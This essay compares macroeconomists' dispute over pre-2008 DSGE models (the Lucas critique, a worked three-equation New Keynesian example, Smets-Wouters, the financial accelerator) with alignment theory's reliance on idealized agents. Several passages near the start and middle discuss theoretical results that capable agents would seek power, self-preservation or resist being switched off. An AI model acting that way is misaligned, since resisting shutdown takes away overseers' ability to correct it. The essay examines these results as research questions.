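# What macroeconomics' dispute over its crisis-era models can teach alignment theory about idealized agents

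## Why compare economic models with models of AI agents?

Macroeconomists study why output and employment rise and fall across whole economies, what drives inflation, and what governments and central banks can do about either. AI alignment researchers study how to make artificial agents act as their builders and users intend. Theorists in both fields use mathematical models of agents far more rational than any real one, and have to decide how useful results about such agents are outside the model. Macroeconomists had to debate that question publicly after the 2008 financial crisis.

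Olivier Blanchard's *The State of Macro*, published in August 2008, surveyed three decades of research on booms and recessions. He wrote that the field had once looked like a battlefield, but that economists had since come to share a picture of how fluctuations arise and a method for studying them. He judged that "the state of macro is good." On 15 September Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy. Lending between banks froze, and the United States and much of Europe went into their deepest recession since the Second World War.

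Setting the two events side by side is a little unfair to Blanchard. Financial markets had been in trouble for a year when he wrote, and he conceded that the basic model's account of asset prices fell short, because financial institutions matter and losses to their capital can hurt the whole economy. He could also cite older theories of how falling collateral values choke off lending, and of how banks that borrow short and lend long can run out of cash. But the basic model taught in graduate courses included none of this. Economists already knew about bank runs, so the dispute that followed was over whether the assumptions of their standard models had kept such things out of view, and whether that discredited the models or only showed where to extend them.

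Alignment theorists face the same kind of question. They prove results about expected-utility maximizers, which always pick the option with the highest probability-weighted value under one fixed utility function, and about unbounded optimizers such as AIXI, which have no limit on computation. From these idealized agents they derive warnings such as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as power or self-preservation. The AI systems that companies deploy are trained neural networks with finite computation and no utility function that anyone wrote down. If the results do not carry over to these systems, much of the theory describes agents nobody will build, but if they do, dismissing the theory as unrealistic would be a serious mistake. The comparison is useful because economists have argued over their version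 of this question for much longer and have a real catastrophe as evidence.

### The two kinds of model

A macroeconomic equilibrium model is an artificial economy. The modeller specifies what households want and what firms can produce, assumes each does the best it can, and looks for prices and quantities at which all their plans are compatible. In the dominant type, the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, households and firms plan over time, random shocks keep hitting the economy, and the modeller solves for all markets at once. Households and firms normally have rational expectations, meaning that they forecast as well as the model allows, and often a single representative agent stands in for all households. The modeller adds some departures from perfect markets, most commonly prices that firms cannot change at will. In 2008, as Blanchard noted, nearly every central bank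 had such a model or wanted one. Eight years later he was somewhat less enthusiastic. According to Bruegel's *The state of macro redux* (2016), he thought DSGE models should be the structure in which economists combine their findings, but did not yet serve that purpose.

A formal model of an AI agent is often like a model of an economy with one inhabitant. The theorist specifies what the agent can observe, what it can do and how its surroundings respond. The agent has beliefs expressed as probabilities, a measure of how good each outcome is, and a rule for choosing, usually to take the action with the best expected outcome. The theorist then works out what such an agent would do, for instance whether it would let a person switch it off, without having to build or train anything. These models resemble the economists' models because both descend from the theory of rational choice that John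 von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s.

### Idealizations, temporary and permanent

An idealization is a deliberately false or simplified assumption that makes a model tractable or isolates one mechanism. This differs from an omission: a theory of a gas can leave out the colour of the flask and be no less accurate, but if it treats the molecules as exerting no force on one another, it contains a deliberate falsehood. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) accordingly describes idealizations as distortions. The distinction can blur, because leaving out something important may make the rest of the model false. Blanchard called two of the three equations in the basic macroeconomic model of his day "patently false". One leaves out investment, so that consumer spending makes up all demand, and the other makes inflation depend on expectations of the future but not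 on the past. He still thought economists could learn things from the model that they could not learn from its looser predecessor.

False assumptions serve different purposes in a model. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) distinguishes three kinds of assumption. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism the modeller cares about and hopes is real. Galilean assumptions remove a disturbing influence, as when a physicist ignores friction. Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable. In the basic macroeconomic model, the claim that prices are sticky is substantial. Economists usually represent it by assuming that each firm may change its price only at random moments, an approach that is popular because it simplifies the algebra.

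The philosopher Ernan McMullin thought an idealization earns trust when the modeller can later remove the falsehood in it. His example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which ignored relativity although the electron moves at a noticeable fraction of the speed of light. A few years later, Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to the model. His version predicted fine detail in hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's had missed, and it reduced to Bohr's wherever the electron was slow enough. Bohr's main results therefore had not depended on ignoring relativity. The philosopher Angela Potochnik objects that scientists keep some idealizations for good, because they make the important cause visible or the calculation possible.

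Luo and Chua take a position between these two. They argue that scientists never have the undistorted description they would need to remove every idealization, but can compare an idealized model with a less idealized one to learn the range in which it can be trusted. This standard seems right, but it is hard to meet outside physics. Kuorikoski and colleagues point out that economists have no fundamental theory from which to calculate how much distortion each assumption introduces. Alignment theorists don't have one either. Unlimited computation, for example, could be a temporary idealization that theorists will one day replace with a large finite amount, or a permanent one that they keep because real limits make the mathematics intractable.

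### External validity and robustness

A result from a model or study has external validity if it also holds for the real systems to which people apply it. The term comes from experimental social science, where, for example, a teaching method that works in one school may fail in another. A proof guarantees that a conclusion follows from a model's assumptions, but not that it holds for real systems.

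False assumptions alone do not rule out external validity. In *The vanity of rigour in economics*, Cartwright (2009) argues that critics unfairly blame economics for using them. She likens theoretical models to Galilean experiments, which remove disturbances so that one cause can act alone. According to Kuorikoski and colleagues, she worries about the tractability assumptions, which most need checking but which, she complains, economists rarely check.

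The standard way to check them is robustness analysis, which tests whether a conclusion survives when the assumptions behind it change. The classic statement comes from biology, in Levins's (1966) *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Levins used three models to ask whether species in an uncertain environment will evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. The first had just two environments and assumed that every type of organism loses fitness in the same way as conditions move away from its ideal. The second allowed a continuous range of environments and fixed the total fitness that a population could spread across them. Both assumed that evolution heads for the best available population, so the third instead followed the inheritance of a single gene with two variants. All three gave the same answer, and Levins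 called such a result a robust theorem.

Levins also gave an example that fails the test. In the textbook equation for population growth, a species that breeds faster ends up with a smaller average population. Adding one term for outside predators can reverse this result. He thought the original result was interesting but too fragile to assert as a fact of biology.

Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that much of theoretical economics consists of the same exercise. If a result disappears when a substantial assumption is changed, economists have learned that the mechanism matters, but if it disappears when a tractability assumption is changed, they have reason to suspect that the mathematics produced it. Blanchard came close to describing a case of the second kind. Central banks care a great deal about anchoring what people expect inflation to be several years ahead, and in the basic model this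 does make inflation easier to control. But the formal argument depends heavily on the model's convenient treatment of sticky prices. Blanchard doubted that a firm setting its price for the next quarter gives much thought to inflation five years out, so part of the policy doctrine may have rested on an assumption made for mathematical convenience.

Scholars disagree about how much confidence a robust result deserves. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, regard robustness analysis as a method of discovery rather than confirmation. According to a reply by Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, they argue that robust theorems cannot specify causal mechanisms and that models are rarely independent in the way the method requires. The argument about independence is hard to dismiss. Two witnesses add to each other's credibility only if one could be wrong without the other being wrong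 too, and economists tend to copy from one another's models. Blanchard complained that researchers passed doubtful assumptions from model to model with little discussion, and that they used nearly identical models for rich and emerging economies. Still, the original claim by Kuorikoski and colleagues was modest enough to survive this objection. They claimed that a result that holds under several different tractability assumptions is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. Robustness analysis provides no information about an assumption that every model shares.

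### Friedman's defence

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts rather than by how realistic its assumptions are. One of his examples was the law of falling bodies, which is strictly true only in a vacuum. It gives almost exactly the right time for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but a very wrong one for a feather. We have to test the law to find out which objects it works for, because measuring the air pressure isn't enough. Friedman argued that firms may behave as if they had calculated the most profitable course, much as an expert billiard player shoots as if solving equations. Firms whose habits are far from profitable tend to lose resources and close, so the as-if description can predict well even though no manager does the calculations.

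Mäki argues in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that Friedman's essay contains ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients from which readers can assemble several different positions. One often neglected ingredient is Friedman's view that the statement of where a formula works is part of the hypothesis itself. Finding that boundary requires testing the formula both where it works and where it fails. American output had been unusually steady since the early 1980s, so macroeconomists in 2008 had plenty of recent experience with calm and very little with financial collapse. Nobody has observed AI systems more capable than today's in either kind of condition.

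Friedman's point about failing businesses resembles the coherence arguments in alignment theory. According to these arguments, capable agents will act like expected-utility maximizers because agents that don't can be exploited or make dominated choices, which are worse than an available alternative whatever happens. Neither Friedman's point nor the coherence arguments establish how strong the pressure is or how close to the ideal it pushes the survivors.

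### What a checkerboard can teach

Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation shows how a plainly false model can be useful. Counters of two colours sit on a checkerboard with some squares empty. Each counter stays where it is if at least a certain share of its neighbours match its colour, and otherwise moves to an empty square. Even when the required share is below half, so that no counter needs to be in the majority among its neighbours, the counters tend to end up in large blocks of one colour.

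No city works like the model, in which moving costs nothing, no landlord or bank turns anyone away, and residents care about only one thing. But the model shows that mild preferences can be enough to divide a city sharply, so a divided city need not be full of people who insist on living among their own kind. Philosophers of science call this a how-possibly explanation. It does not show that mild preferences divided Chicago, still less that laws against housing discrimination are pointless. Those conclusions would need evidence from outside the model, such as records of who applied for mortgages and who got them. Robustness analysis helps only partly. Social scientists check how the outcome depends on the rule for relocating, as Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen mention, but testing a hundred rules reveals nothing about discrimination if none of them includes it.

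A proof that some idealized agent would resist being switched off is useful at least because it shows that resistance requires no malice or survival instinct, only a goal that being switched off would frustrate. The proof does not establish whether a particular AI system resists, or whether it does so for that reason.

### Four ways for a model to fail

A model can fail in several ways. The mildest is a failure of timing, in which the model allows for an event but doesn't predict when it will happen, or predicts the wrong date. For example, a theory of bank runs can explain why a bank funded by short-term loans is fragile without predicting when its lenders will withdraw their money. Similarly, an alignment theorist may expect sufficiently capable agents to seek power without being able to say how capable they must be.

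A failure of representation is more fundamental, because nothing in the model corresponds to the event. Blanchard pointed out that the basic model he surveyed had no unemployment, since people in it chose how much to work. Similarly, a model without banks cannot produce a bank run, whatever numbers the modeller uses, and a model that places an agent outside the world it acts on cannot show that agent rewriting its own program.

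A model can also fail at guidance, meaning that it doesn't help people decide what to do once the event has arrived. Officials in a banking crisis must choose between guaranteeing deposits, buying bad loans and putting public money into the banks, but the basic model's only policy instrument was the interest rate. A model can fail at guidance without failing at representation, and vice versa. A model with no banks may still be a sound guide to setting interest rates once spending has collapsed, while a model that includes bank runs may allow so many outcomes that officials cannot use it to rank the remedies. Similarly, an engineer who accepts that most goals give an agent some reason to avoid shutdown still does not know what to change in training.

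False confidence is a failure in how people use a model, and good models can lead to it too. People who work for years with a model in which crises never happen may come to think crises are unlikely. In alignment, people may read a proof about unbounded optimizers and conclude that disaster is certain for systems the proof does not cover. They may also learn that no real system meets the proof's assumptions and conclude that the danger has been refuted, though a conclusion can be true even when one argument for it fails. Fixing one of these failures does not fix the others. Economists who add banks to a model fix how it represents the economy, but they may be no better at predicting when the next crisis will come, and they may trust the model more than they did before.

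## How did the pre-crisis models work, and what did they leave out?

The models that central banks used in 2008 grew out of an argument about inflation in the 1970s. Until then, economists had forecast the economy with large systems of equations fitted to past data, with separate equations for consumer spending, investment, wages and prices. Most of these systems contained a Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Taken at face value, the curve meant that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation, and simulations on the large models gave the same result.

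### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that simulations of a new policy could mislead even if every equation described the past perfectly. The equations summarise what people chose to do under the old policy. Those choices depended on what people expected, and a new policy changes their expectations, so the patterns the equations describe may change too. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

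Lucas showed how this could happen to the Phillips curve. He imagined sellers in many separate markets who see the price of their own product immediately but don't yet know how prices in general are changing. When a seller's price rises, the cause may be higher demand for that product, which is a reason to produce more, or a rise in all prices, which is not. Sellers can't tell which it is, so they sensibly produce a little more. Output across the economy is therefore above normal whenever prices are higher than sellers expected.

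Suppose that each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent, and that sellers expect 2% inflation. Output is then 1% above normal in a year with 4% inflation and 1% below normal in a year with none, so plotting output against inflation gives an upward-sloping line. But if the government aims for 4% every year, sellers come to expect it, and output returns to normal with inflation twice as high as before. Regaining the extra 1% would take 6% inflation, and the gain would last only until sellers expected that too. If the new policy makes inflation more erratic, the slope of the line can also change, because sellers learn that a higher price usually reflects general inflation and respond to it less.

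Economists had estimated how much a tax credit for buying machinery would raise investment, treating each change in the credit as permanent. But governments often used the credit as a temporary stimulus, and a firm that expects it to end soon has a strong reason to buy next year's machines now. Lucas calculated that a credit absent for five years on average and then available for one could have about 4.5 times the effect given by the standard method.

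Lucas accepted that the large models forecast well. Forecasters kept them accurate partly by hand: when an equation had missed in the same direction for several quarters, they shifted its constant to compensate. This worked for the next few quarters if policy stayed the same, but a good forecasting record was no evidence that a model could predict the effects of a new policy.

### Building from individual choices

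The remedy was to model what a change of policy leaves alone. Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, explained the reasoning in the bank's *Modern Macroeconomic Models as Tools for Economic Policy* (2010). If the central bank changes how it sets interest rates, the relation between interest rates and investment will change, but people's preferences and firms' technology will not. A modeller who specifies preferences and technology can work out what people would choose under each policy. DSGE models therefore start from individual households and firms, and the modeller has to specify what they expect. Rational expectations gave modellers a single way to do this in every model. Kocherlakota called the assumption "clearly unrealistic", but replacing it had proved difficult.

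The first generation of these models, in the 1980s, implied that recessions were mostly efficient responses to events such as a rise in the price of oil, so governments should not fight them. Kocherlakota suspected that this conclusion owed a good deal to slow computers, though he admitted that his reading was idiosyncratic. An economy is much easier to solve if its outcome is also the best one available, because the modeller can solve a single maximization problem instead of tracking how many separate plans interact. Most researchers could solve only economies of this kind, in which any intervention makes things worse. If he was right, an assumption made to keep the models solvable had led to a major policy conclusion, which weakened once economists could solve models in which prices are slow to adjust.

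Korinek (2015), in *Thoughts on DSGE Macroeconomics*, doubts that building models from individual choices was either necessary or sufficient to meet Lucas's objection. Many central banks added inflation expectations to their older models without rebuilding them from households upwards. The new models also often contain households that behave unlike any economists have measured. To reproduce the swings in employment over a recession, modellers typically assume that people's working hours respond to pay about ten times as strongly as studies of individual workers find. If modellers choose that number to fit national statistics, it may well shift when policy does, just as the old equations did.

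### Three equations

The simplest of the models with slow-moving prices is the New Keynesian model, the basic model that Blanchard surveyed. It has three equations:

x = E[x′] − (1/s)(i − E[p′] − r)

p = bE[p′] + kx

i = 1.5p + 0.125x

Here x is the output gap (the percentage by which output differs from what it would be if all prices could adjust freely), p is inflation, and i is the interest rate that the central bank sets. A prime marks next quarter's value, and E[ ] means the value people expect, so E[p′] is expected inflation. The natural rate of interest, r, is the real rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) that would keep the output gap at zero. The values of p, i and r are differences from their normal levels, in percentage points per quarter.

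The first equation describes household spending, the only source of demand in this model. Households prefer to keep their spending steady, but when the real interest rate is high they spend less now and more later. The number s measures how much they dislike shifting spending over time, so when s is large, interest rates have little effect. The equation includes expected output because households that expect to be better off next quarter want to spend some of the gain now.

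The second equation is a new version of the Phillips curve. A firm that gets a chance to change its price knows it may be stuck with the new one for a while, so it considers future costs as well as present ones. Costs rise when output is above normal, which is why the equation includes x, the output gap. k measures how strongly inflation responds to the output gap, and it is small when firms rarely change their prices. b, slightly below one, is the weight on next quarter relative to this one.

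The third equation is the central bank's rule, a version of one that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993. When inflation rises by one point, the bank raises its interest rate by 1.5 points. Because the bank's rate rises by more than inflation, the real interest rate rises, which discourages spending and brings inflation back down. Taylor's coefficient on output was 0.5 for annual interest rates, and dividing it by four gives the 0.125 for quarterly rates.

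### A worked example

Let s be 1, b be 0.99 and k be 0.1. Suppose r suddenly falls by one point, perhaps because households have become nervous and want to save, and 80% of the remaining fall carries over into each new quarter. This is a big shock, since one point per quarter is four points at an annual rate.

Nothing else disturbs this economy, so output and inflation fade at the same pace as r. People with rational expectations know this, so they expect next quarter's output gap and inflation to be 0.8 times today's. Putting that into the second equation gives p = 0.792p + 0.1x, or p = 0.48x. The central bank's rule then gives i = 0.85x. Substituting both results into the first equation gives x = 1.51r. Output therefore falls by about 1.5% and inflation by about 0.7 percentage points.

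| Quarters after the shock | Natural rate r | Output gap x | Inflation p | Policy rate i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.51 | −0.73 | −1.28 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −1.21 | −0.58 | −1.02 |
| 2 | −0.64 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.82 |
| 3 | −0.51 | −0.77 | −0.37 | −0.65 |
| 8 | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

About half the effect is gone after three quarters. Much of the initial drop comes from expectations. If the same fall in r lasted only one quarter, and everyone knew it, output would fall by about 0.8% and inflation by less than 0.1 points.

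The example also shows how the model deals with the Lucas critique. If the central bank responds to inflation with a coefficient of 2 instead of 1.5, the same shock lowers output by 1.1% instead of 1.5%. An economist using the model would predict this change correctly, provided that s, b and k stay the same when the rule changes, while one relying on the effect measured under the old rule would not.

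A shock ten times as large lowers output by 15.1% and inflation by 7.3 points, exactly ten times as much as before, and half the effect is still gone in three quarters. The equations are linear because modellers replace the curved relationships of the full theory with straight lines that match them near the economy's normal state. This approximation is good for small disturbances, but it leaves out any threshold beyond which the economy behaves differently. In a bank run, a slight loss of confidence can turn an ordinary day into a collapse, because each depositor's best move depends on what the others do. In the three-equation model, nobody panics or defaults, however large the shock, and the economy always heads back to normal. Korinek points out that modellers who assume such a return have less reason to worry about forces that could push an economy further and further from normal.

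### From three equations to fourteen

Central banks needed models that fit their data better. In the three-equation model, a shock has its largest effect immediately, whereas actual spending and investment respond gradually. Early DSGE models also had only one or two kinds of shock, so their variables moved together far more closely than real ones do. According to the Minneapolis Fed essay, poor fit was the main reason policymakers kept using models from the 1960s and 1970s until the late 1990s. In 2003, Frank Smets and Raf Wouters, economists at the European Central Bank and the National Bank of Belgium, showed that a richer version could fit European data, and central banks around the world then adopted such models.

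In 2007 the same two economists, Smets and Wouters, did this for the United States in *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles*. Their model has fourteen equations. Households have habits, so they cut their spending slowly, and firms pay a cost for changing their rate of investment abruptly. Wages are sticky as well as prices. Seven kinds of shock hit the economy, including changes in productivity, government spending and the central bank's behaviour. Without habits, investment and the other additions, the equations for spending and inflation reduce to the simple ones above.

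Smets and Wouters estimated the model from seven quarterly series for 1966 to 2004: output, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate. They used Bayesian methods, which start with a plausible range for each number and revise it using the data. They first assumed that a firm has a 50% chance of being unable to reset its price in a given quarter. The estimate rose to about 66% after they used the data, which means that a typical price lasts for three quarters. For the central bank's rule, they started with the two coefficients from the worked example, and the estimated response to inflation rose from 1.5 to about 2.

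They then tested the model on data that had not been used to estimate it, first estimating it up to the end of 1989 and then forecasting the following fifteen years, with the estimates updated once a year. They compared its forecasts with those of a statistical model that contains no economic theory and predicts each series from the recent values of all seven. The DSGE model's typical error for output three years ahead was 32% smaller. It did worse on the interest rate over the next two quarters, but over longer horizons it beat the statistical model on every series. This was impressive for a model with so much theory built into it. Until then, central bankers had reason to think they had to choose between a model that fitted the data and one they could use to compare policies.

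The test period was calm, though. The United States had only two small recessions between 1982 and 2007, according to Kocherlakota's Minneapolis Fed essay. Korinek makes a related objection to the usual practice of judging DSGE models by whether they reproduce the typical size of fluctuations and how variables move together. Financial crises are rare, extreme events that barely affect such averages, and different shocks may drive them, so a good model of crises might do rather badly on the standard checks.

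Smets and Wouters also estimated their model separately for 1966–79, when inflation was high, and for 1984–2004, when it was low and stable. Most of the parameters describing households and firms changed little, as the defence against the Lucas critique requires. But the chance that a firm could not reset its price in a given quarter rose from 55% to 73%, so prices lasted nearly four quarters on average instead of just over two. Smets and Wouters suggested that firms lose less by leaving prices unchanged when inflation is low and stable. That is plausible, and if it is right, price stickiness depends partly on policy. A central bank that used the model to study a return to high inflation would then be holding price stickiness fixed when it would probably change.

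The other result is that, in the model, the calmer economy after 1984 came mostly from milder shocks. The paper estimates how much output growth would have varied in that period if one thing at a time had stayed as it was in the 1970s. Bringing back the old policy rule, or the old behaviour of households and firms, made almost no difference. With the old shocks, growth would have varied about two-thirds more. The shocks come from outside the model, so it gave no basis for predicting whether they would stay mild.

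### What the models lacked

Even this large model has no banks. Finance enters through one of the seven shocks, the "risk premium", which is a gap between the central bank's interest rate and the return that households require on their assets. When the gap widens, households spend less and firms invest less, which is roughly what happens when credit dries up. But the model doesn't explain why the gap widens, and nothing that borrowers or lenders did earlier makes it more likely to widen. The gap also closes quickly, with only about a fifth of a disturbance left after one quarter and a twentieth after two, on the estimates for 1966 to 2004. To represent a credit freeze that lasts for a year, the modeller would have to add a series of separate shocks.

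Nobody defaults in typical pre-crisis models either. Households and firms can borrow against all their future income and insure themselves against every risk. Because everyone repays, lenders have no need to check on borrowers or hold capital against losses, and it hardly matters who owes what to whom. This makes the models far easier to solve, but it also means a country deep in debt behaves just like one that is not.

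Full insurance also makes the representative agent reasonable. If everyone is insured against losing a job, everyone's spending rises and falls together, and the modeller can replace them all with one household. The Minneapolis Fed essay shows how much this leaves out. Output per person in the United States fell by about 4% between June 2008 and June 2009. Spread evenly, that loss would be two weeks' pay for each person and would return people to what they earned in 2006. But most people kept their jobs, while others lost half their income or more. A model that includes such differences has to track how the distribution of wealth among households changes over time, which takes far more computation than tracking a single household.

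The interest rate also had no floor. People can always hold cash, which pays nothing, so a central bank can't push its rate far below zero. In Smets and Wouters's estimates, the normal rate is about 6% a year, or 1.5% a quarter. The one-point shock in the worked example lowers the quarterly rate by 1.28 points, leaving it just above zero. The shock ten times as large lowers the rate to about minus 45% a year.

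Adding a floor at zero for the central bank's interest rate sharply changes how the three equations behave. If r falls by two points instead of one, output drops by 3.0% without the floor, twice as much as before. With the floor, the central bank's rate is stuck at zero for three quarters. The real interest rate stays too high, so people expect lower inflation, which raises the real rate further. Output drops by 4.9%, so doubling the shock more than triples the drop in output. Economists knew about the floor, since Japan's central bank had cut its rate practically to zero in 1999. Leaving it out was harmless as long as American rates stayed well above zero.

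### The financial accelerator

Some economists had put finance into DSGE models well before 2008. The best-known version is the financial accelerator, published in 1999 by Mark Gertler, Simon Gilchrist and Ben Bernanke, who was chairman of the Federal Reserve when Lehman failed.

Their model is built on a financial friction. A firm knows more about its own business than its lenders do, and when it fails to repay, the lenders have to spend money to find out what is left. They therefore charge more than the safe interest rate, and charge most to firms that have put in little money of their own. If a firm has assets worth 100 and owes 50, a 10% fall in asset prices shrinks its own stake by 20%, from 50 to 40. Borrowing then becomes more expensive, so the firm invests less. When many firms cut investment at once, the prices of machines and buildings fall again, which shrinks the firms' stakes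 further. The friction can therefore make the slump that follows a modest shock larger and longer.

Economists had also tested the accelerator on data before the crisis. In *The financial accelerator in an estimated New Keynesian model*, published online in June 2007, Christensen and Dib (2008) estimated one model with the accelerator and one without it, using American data from after 1979. They found some evidence in favour of the accelerator. It mattered for investment, but its importance for output depended on the kind of shock.

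A result like that gave central banks little reason to rebuild their main models. Kocherlakota says macroeconomists left out the details of finance because those details seemed irrelevant to American recessions since the Second World War and were hard to compute. Researchers usually added one friction at a time, so few if any models combined sticky prices, financial frictions and a realistic labour market. Smets and Wouters noted that their risk-premium shock had effects similar to those of a fall in firms' own stakes in the accelerator model. If a single outside shock like this fits the data about as well as a theory of borrowing, it is a convenient substitute because it takes much less work.

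This was a reasonable choice for the years they had data on. But a shock that imitates the effects of financial trouble cannot show how the trouble builds up, or what a government might do to prevent it. The accelerator would have filled only part of this gap. Firms can default in it, but lenders spread their loans so widely, and set their terms so carefully, that they never lose money, so no bank can fail and depositors have no reason to run. Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist also used the same linear approximation as everyone else, so their accelerator magnifies a large shock in the same proportion as a small one.

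## Did the models miss the crisis because they were idealized?

Within a year of Lehman's failure, economists were publicly blaming one another for the crisis. The most widely read attack was *How Did Economists Get It So Wrong?* (2009) by Paul Krugman, a trade theorist and newspaper columnist who had won the Nobel prize the year before. He wrote that economists had gone astray because they "mistook beauty, clad in impressive-looking mathematics, for truth". The Chicago finance economist John Cochrane replied the same month in *How did Paul Krugman get it so Wrong?* (2009), likening Krugman to a scientist who rejects evolution. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2009) attributed some of the hostility to party politics, which he thought more bitter in the United States than almost anywhere else.

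The dispute mixed together four complaints from critics: that economists had not predicted the crisis, that their models had no place for one, that the models were little help once it came, and that the models had made people far too confident. Unrealistic assumptions explain some of these failures much better than others.

### Predicting the date

The public mostly wanted to know why economists had not seen the crisis coming. Robert Lucas, whose critique had set off the move to DSGE models, replied in *The Economist* with *In defence of the dismal science* (2009). He argued that no set of models will ever forecast sudden falls in asset prices like those that followed Lehman's failure. He relied on the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that the price of a financial asset reflects all generally available relevant information. If economists had a formula that reliably forecast crashes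 a week ahead, investors would sell as soon as they knew it, and prices would fall a week earlier.

Lucas also defended a forecast that critics had mocked. In the summer of 2007 Frederic Mishkin, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, presented reassuring simulations from FRB/US, the Fed's forecasting model. Lucas pointed out that Mishkin had forecast what to expect if no financial crisis occurred. Until Lehman failed, the recession looked much like the other modest downturns since the Second World War.

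Some of the harshest critics agreed with Lucas about timing. Krugman called the failure to predict the crisis the least of the field's problems. Caballero (2010), in *Macroeconomics after the Crisis*, said the failure did not concern him much, since severe crises do so much damage partly because nobody expects them. He added that people who claim to have foreseen this one rarely mention how many crises they predicted that never happened. Cochrane said something similar about Robert Shiller, the Yale economist who had warned for years that house prices might fall. Shiller was right, but being right once is not a good reason to trust his next warning.

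Lucas's argument assumes that investors who know a price is wrong can act on that knowledge. Krugman cited a 1997 paper in which Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed how this assumption can fail. Investors need capital to buy underpriced assets, and even an unjustified plunge in prices can destroy that capital and force them out of the market just when they could steady it. Prices can therefore stay wrong for a long time. But if anything, this makes the date of a crash harder to predict, so Lucas's conclusion about timing still holds.

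### Representing a crisis

Krugman's more serious charge was that economists had been blind to the possibility of a collapse. He wrote that even the New Keynesians departed from perfect markets as little as they could, which left no room for bubbles or banking-system failure. They did so even though much of Asia had suffered a financial crisis in 1997–98 and Argentina a depression-level slump in 2002.

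Colander, Goldberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of the Economics Profession*, traced the gap to the representative agent. In a systemic crisis, trouble spreads from firm to firm until the whole financial system is in danger, but an economy with a single household has nobody for trouble to spread to. They also explained that economists kept the assumption because their mathematical methods for forward-looking agents were manageable only with one such agent. The tools economists developed for these models then kept them from exploring more realistic ones.

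Joseph Stiglitz, another Nobel laureate, made the charge most strongly in *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong* (2017), arguing that a crisis of that form and size could not occur under the core assumptions of DSGE models. When one agent stands in for every household, debts between households cancel out and no household can go bankrupt. Yet in his view the crisis arose because some households had borrowed from others. Stiglitz accepted that all models simplify, but he thought DSGE modellers had simplified the wrong things. They described in great detail how a household plans its spending over an infinite life, where a cruder rule might have been enough, and left out credit, which played a large part in the crisis.

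He also showed how such an omission could reverse a model's advice. Before the crisis, policymakers expected even large losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records, to do little harm to the economy because investors around the world had shared the risk. Sharing risk can help or harm a group of ten banks that can each absorb a loss of 12. If one bank loses 100, it fails, but if all ten have agreed to share their losses, each loses 10 and survives. If the loss is 150, sharing costs each bank 15 and all ten fail, whereas only one would have failed without sharing. In a model where nobody can go bankrupt, no loss is large enough to cause these failures, so spreading risk more widely always looks safer.

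Lucas's defence of Mishkin is much weaker against this charge. A forecast that assumes no crisis should be accompanied by one that assumes a crisis, and the standard models offered no way to produce the second. Lucas said that Mishkin and Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, had both recognised that a crisis was possible, which suggests they knew something their models left out. He added that after Lehman's failure, models very like Mishkin's accurately estimated how far private spending would fall over the next two quarters, once forecasters had added the new information. Krugman described much the same procedure less kindly. He wrote that economists can get such a slump into a New Keynesian model only by adding a fudge factor that depresses spending for no stated reason, and admitted he had done so himself. The sudden fall in the natural rate of interest in the three-equation model is a shock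 of this kind. An economist who knows the size of the shock can calculate the damage, but has to guess how long the shock will last.

*On DSGE Models* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, 2018), a defence of the approach, shows how a model can represent such a crisis. Its example is based on one that other economists published after the crisis. Some banks hold long-term assets worth 120 and owe 100 in short-term debt, which they have to keep renewing. If all their lenders refused to renew, the banks would have to sell everything in a hurry but would still raise more than 100. Lenders know this, so they have no reason to panic. Then house prices slip and the assets are worth 110. The banks are still solvent, but a rushed sale would now raise only 95. A lender who expects the others to refuse should now refuse as well, so a run has become possible. Nobody can say whether or when it will start,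 but a regulator who knew these figures would have good reason to worry. Nothing in the efficient-market hypothesis prevented economists from building such a model before 2008.

The defenders' stronger argument was that economists already had theories of this sort. Cochrane listed researchers such as Douglas Diamond and Gary Gorton and said that a generation of economists had studied why banks take on so much short-term debt, why runs happen, and how government guarantees both prevent runs and encourage recklessness. Caballero, one of the critics, agreed. He divided macroeconomics into a core, mainly DSGE models, and a periphery of smaller models that each isolate one mechanism. Economists in the periphery had studied bubbles, panics and fire sales for years, and his university, MIT, made crises one of the four parts of its first-year doctoral macroeconomics course. Krugman also conceded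 exceptions, including work by Bernanke. So the charge holds against the core models, but not against economics as a whole.

Christiano and colleagues accept that DSGE models did not show the economy's growing vulnerability, but regard this as part of a much wider failure. Nearly all academics, regulators and bankers had failed to notice how large the shadow banking sector had become. Shadow banks fund long-term assets with short-term debt, as banks do, but without deposit insurance or a dependable promise of emergency loans from the central bank. Christiano and colleagues blame the crisis on these firms. American house prices rose roughly two-and-a-half-fold between 1991 and 2006. When prices began to fall, shadow banks that had invested heavily in mortgages could no longer renew their debts.

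If that is right, greater realism might not have helped much. An economist adding banks to the standard model in 2006 would probably have added ordinary ones, whose insured depositors have little reason to run. The model would still have missed the dangerous part of the banking system.

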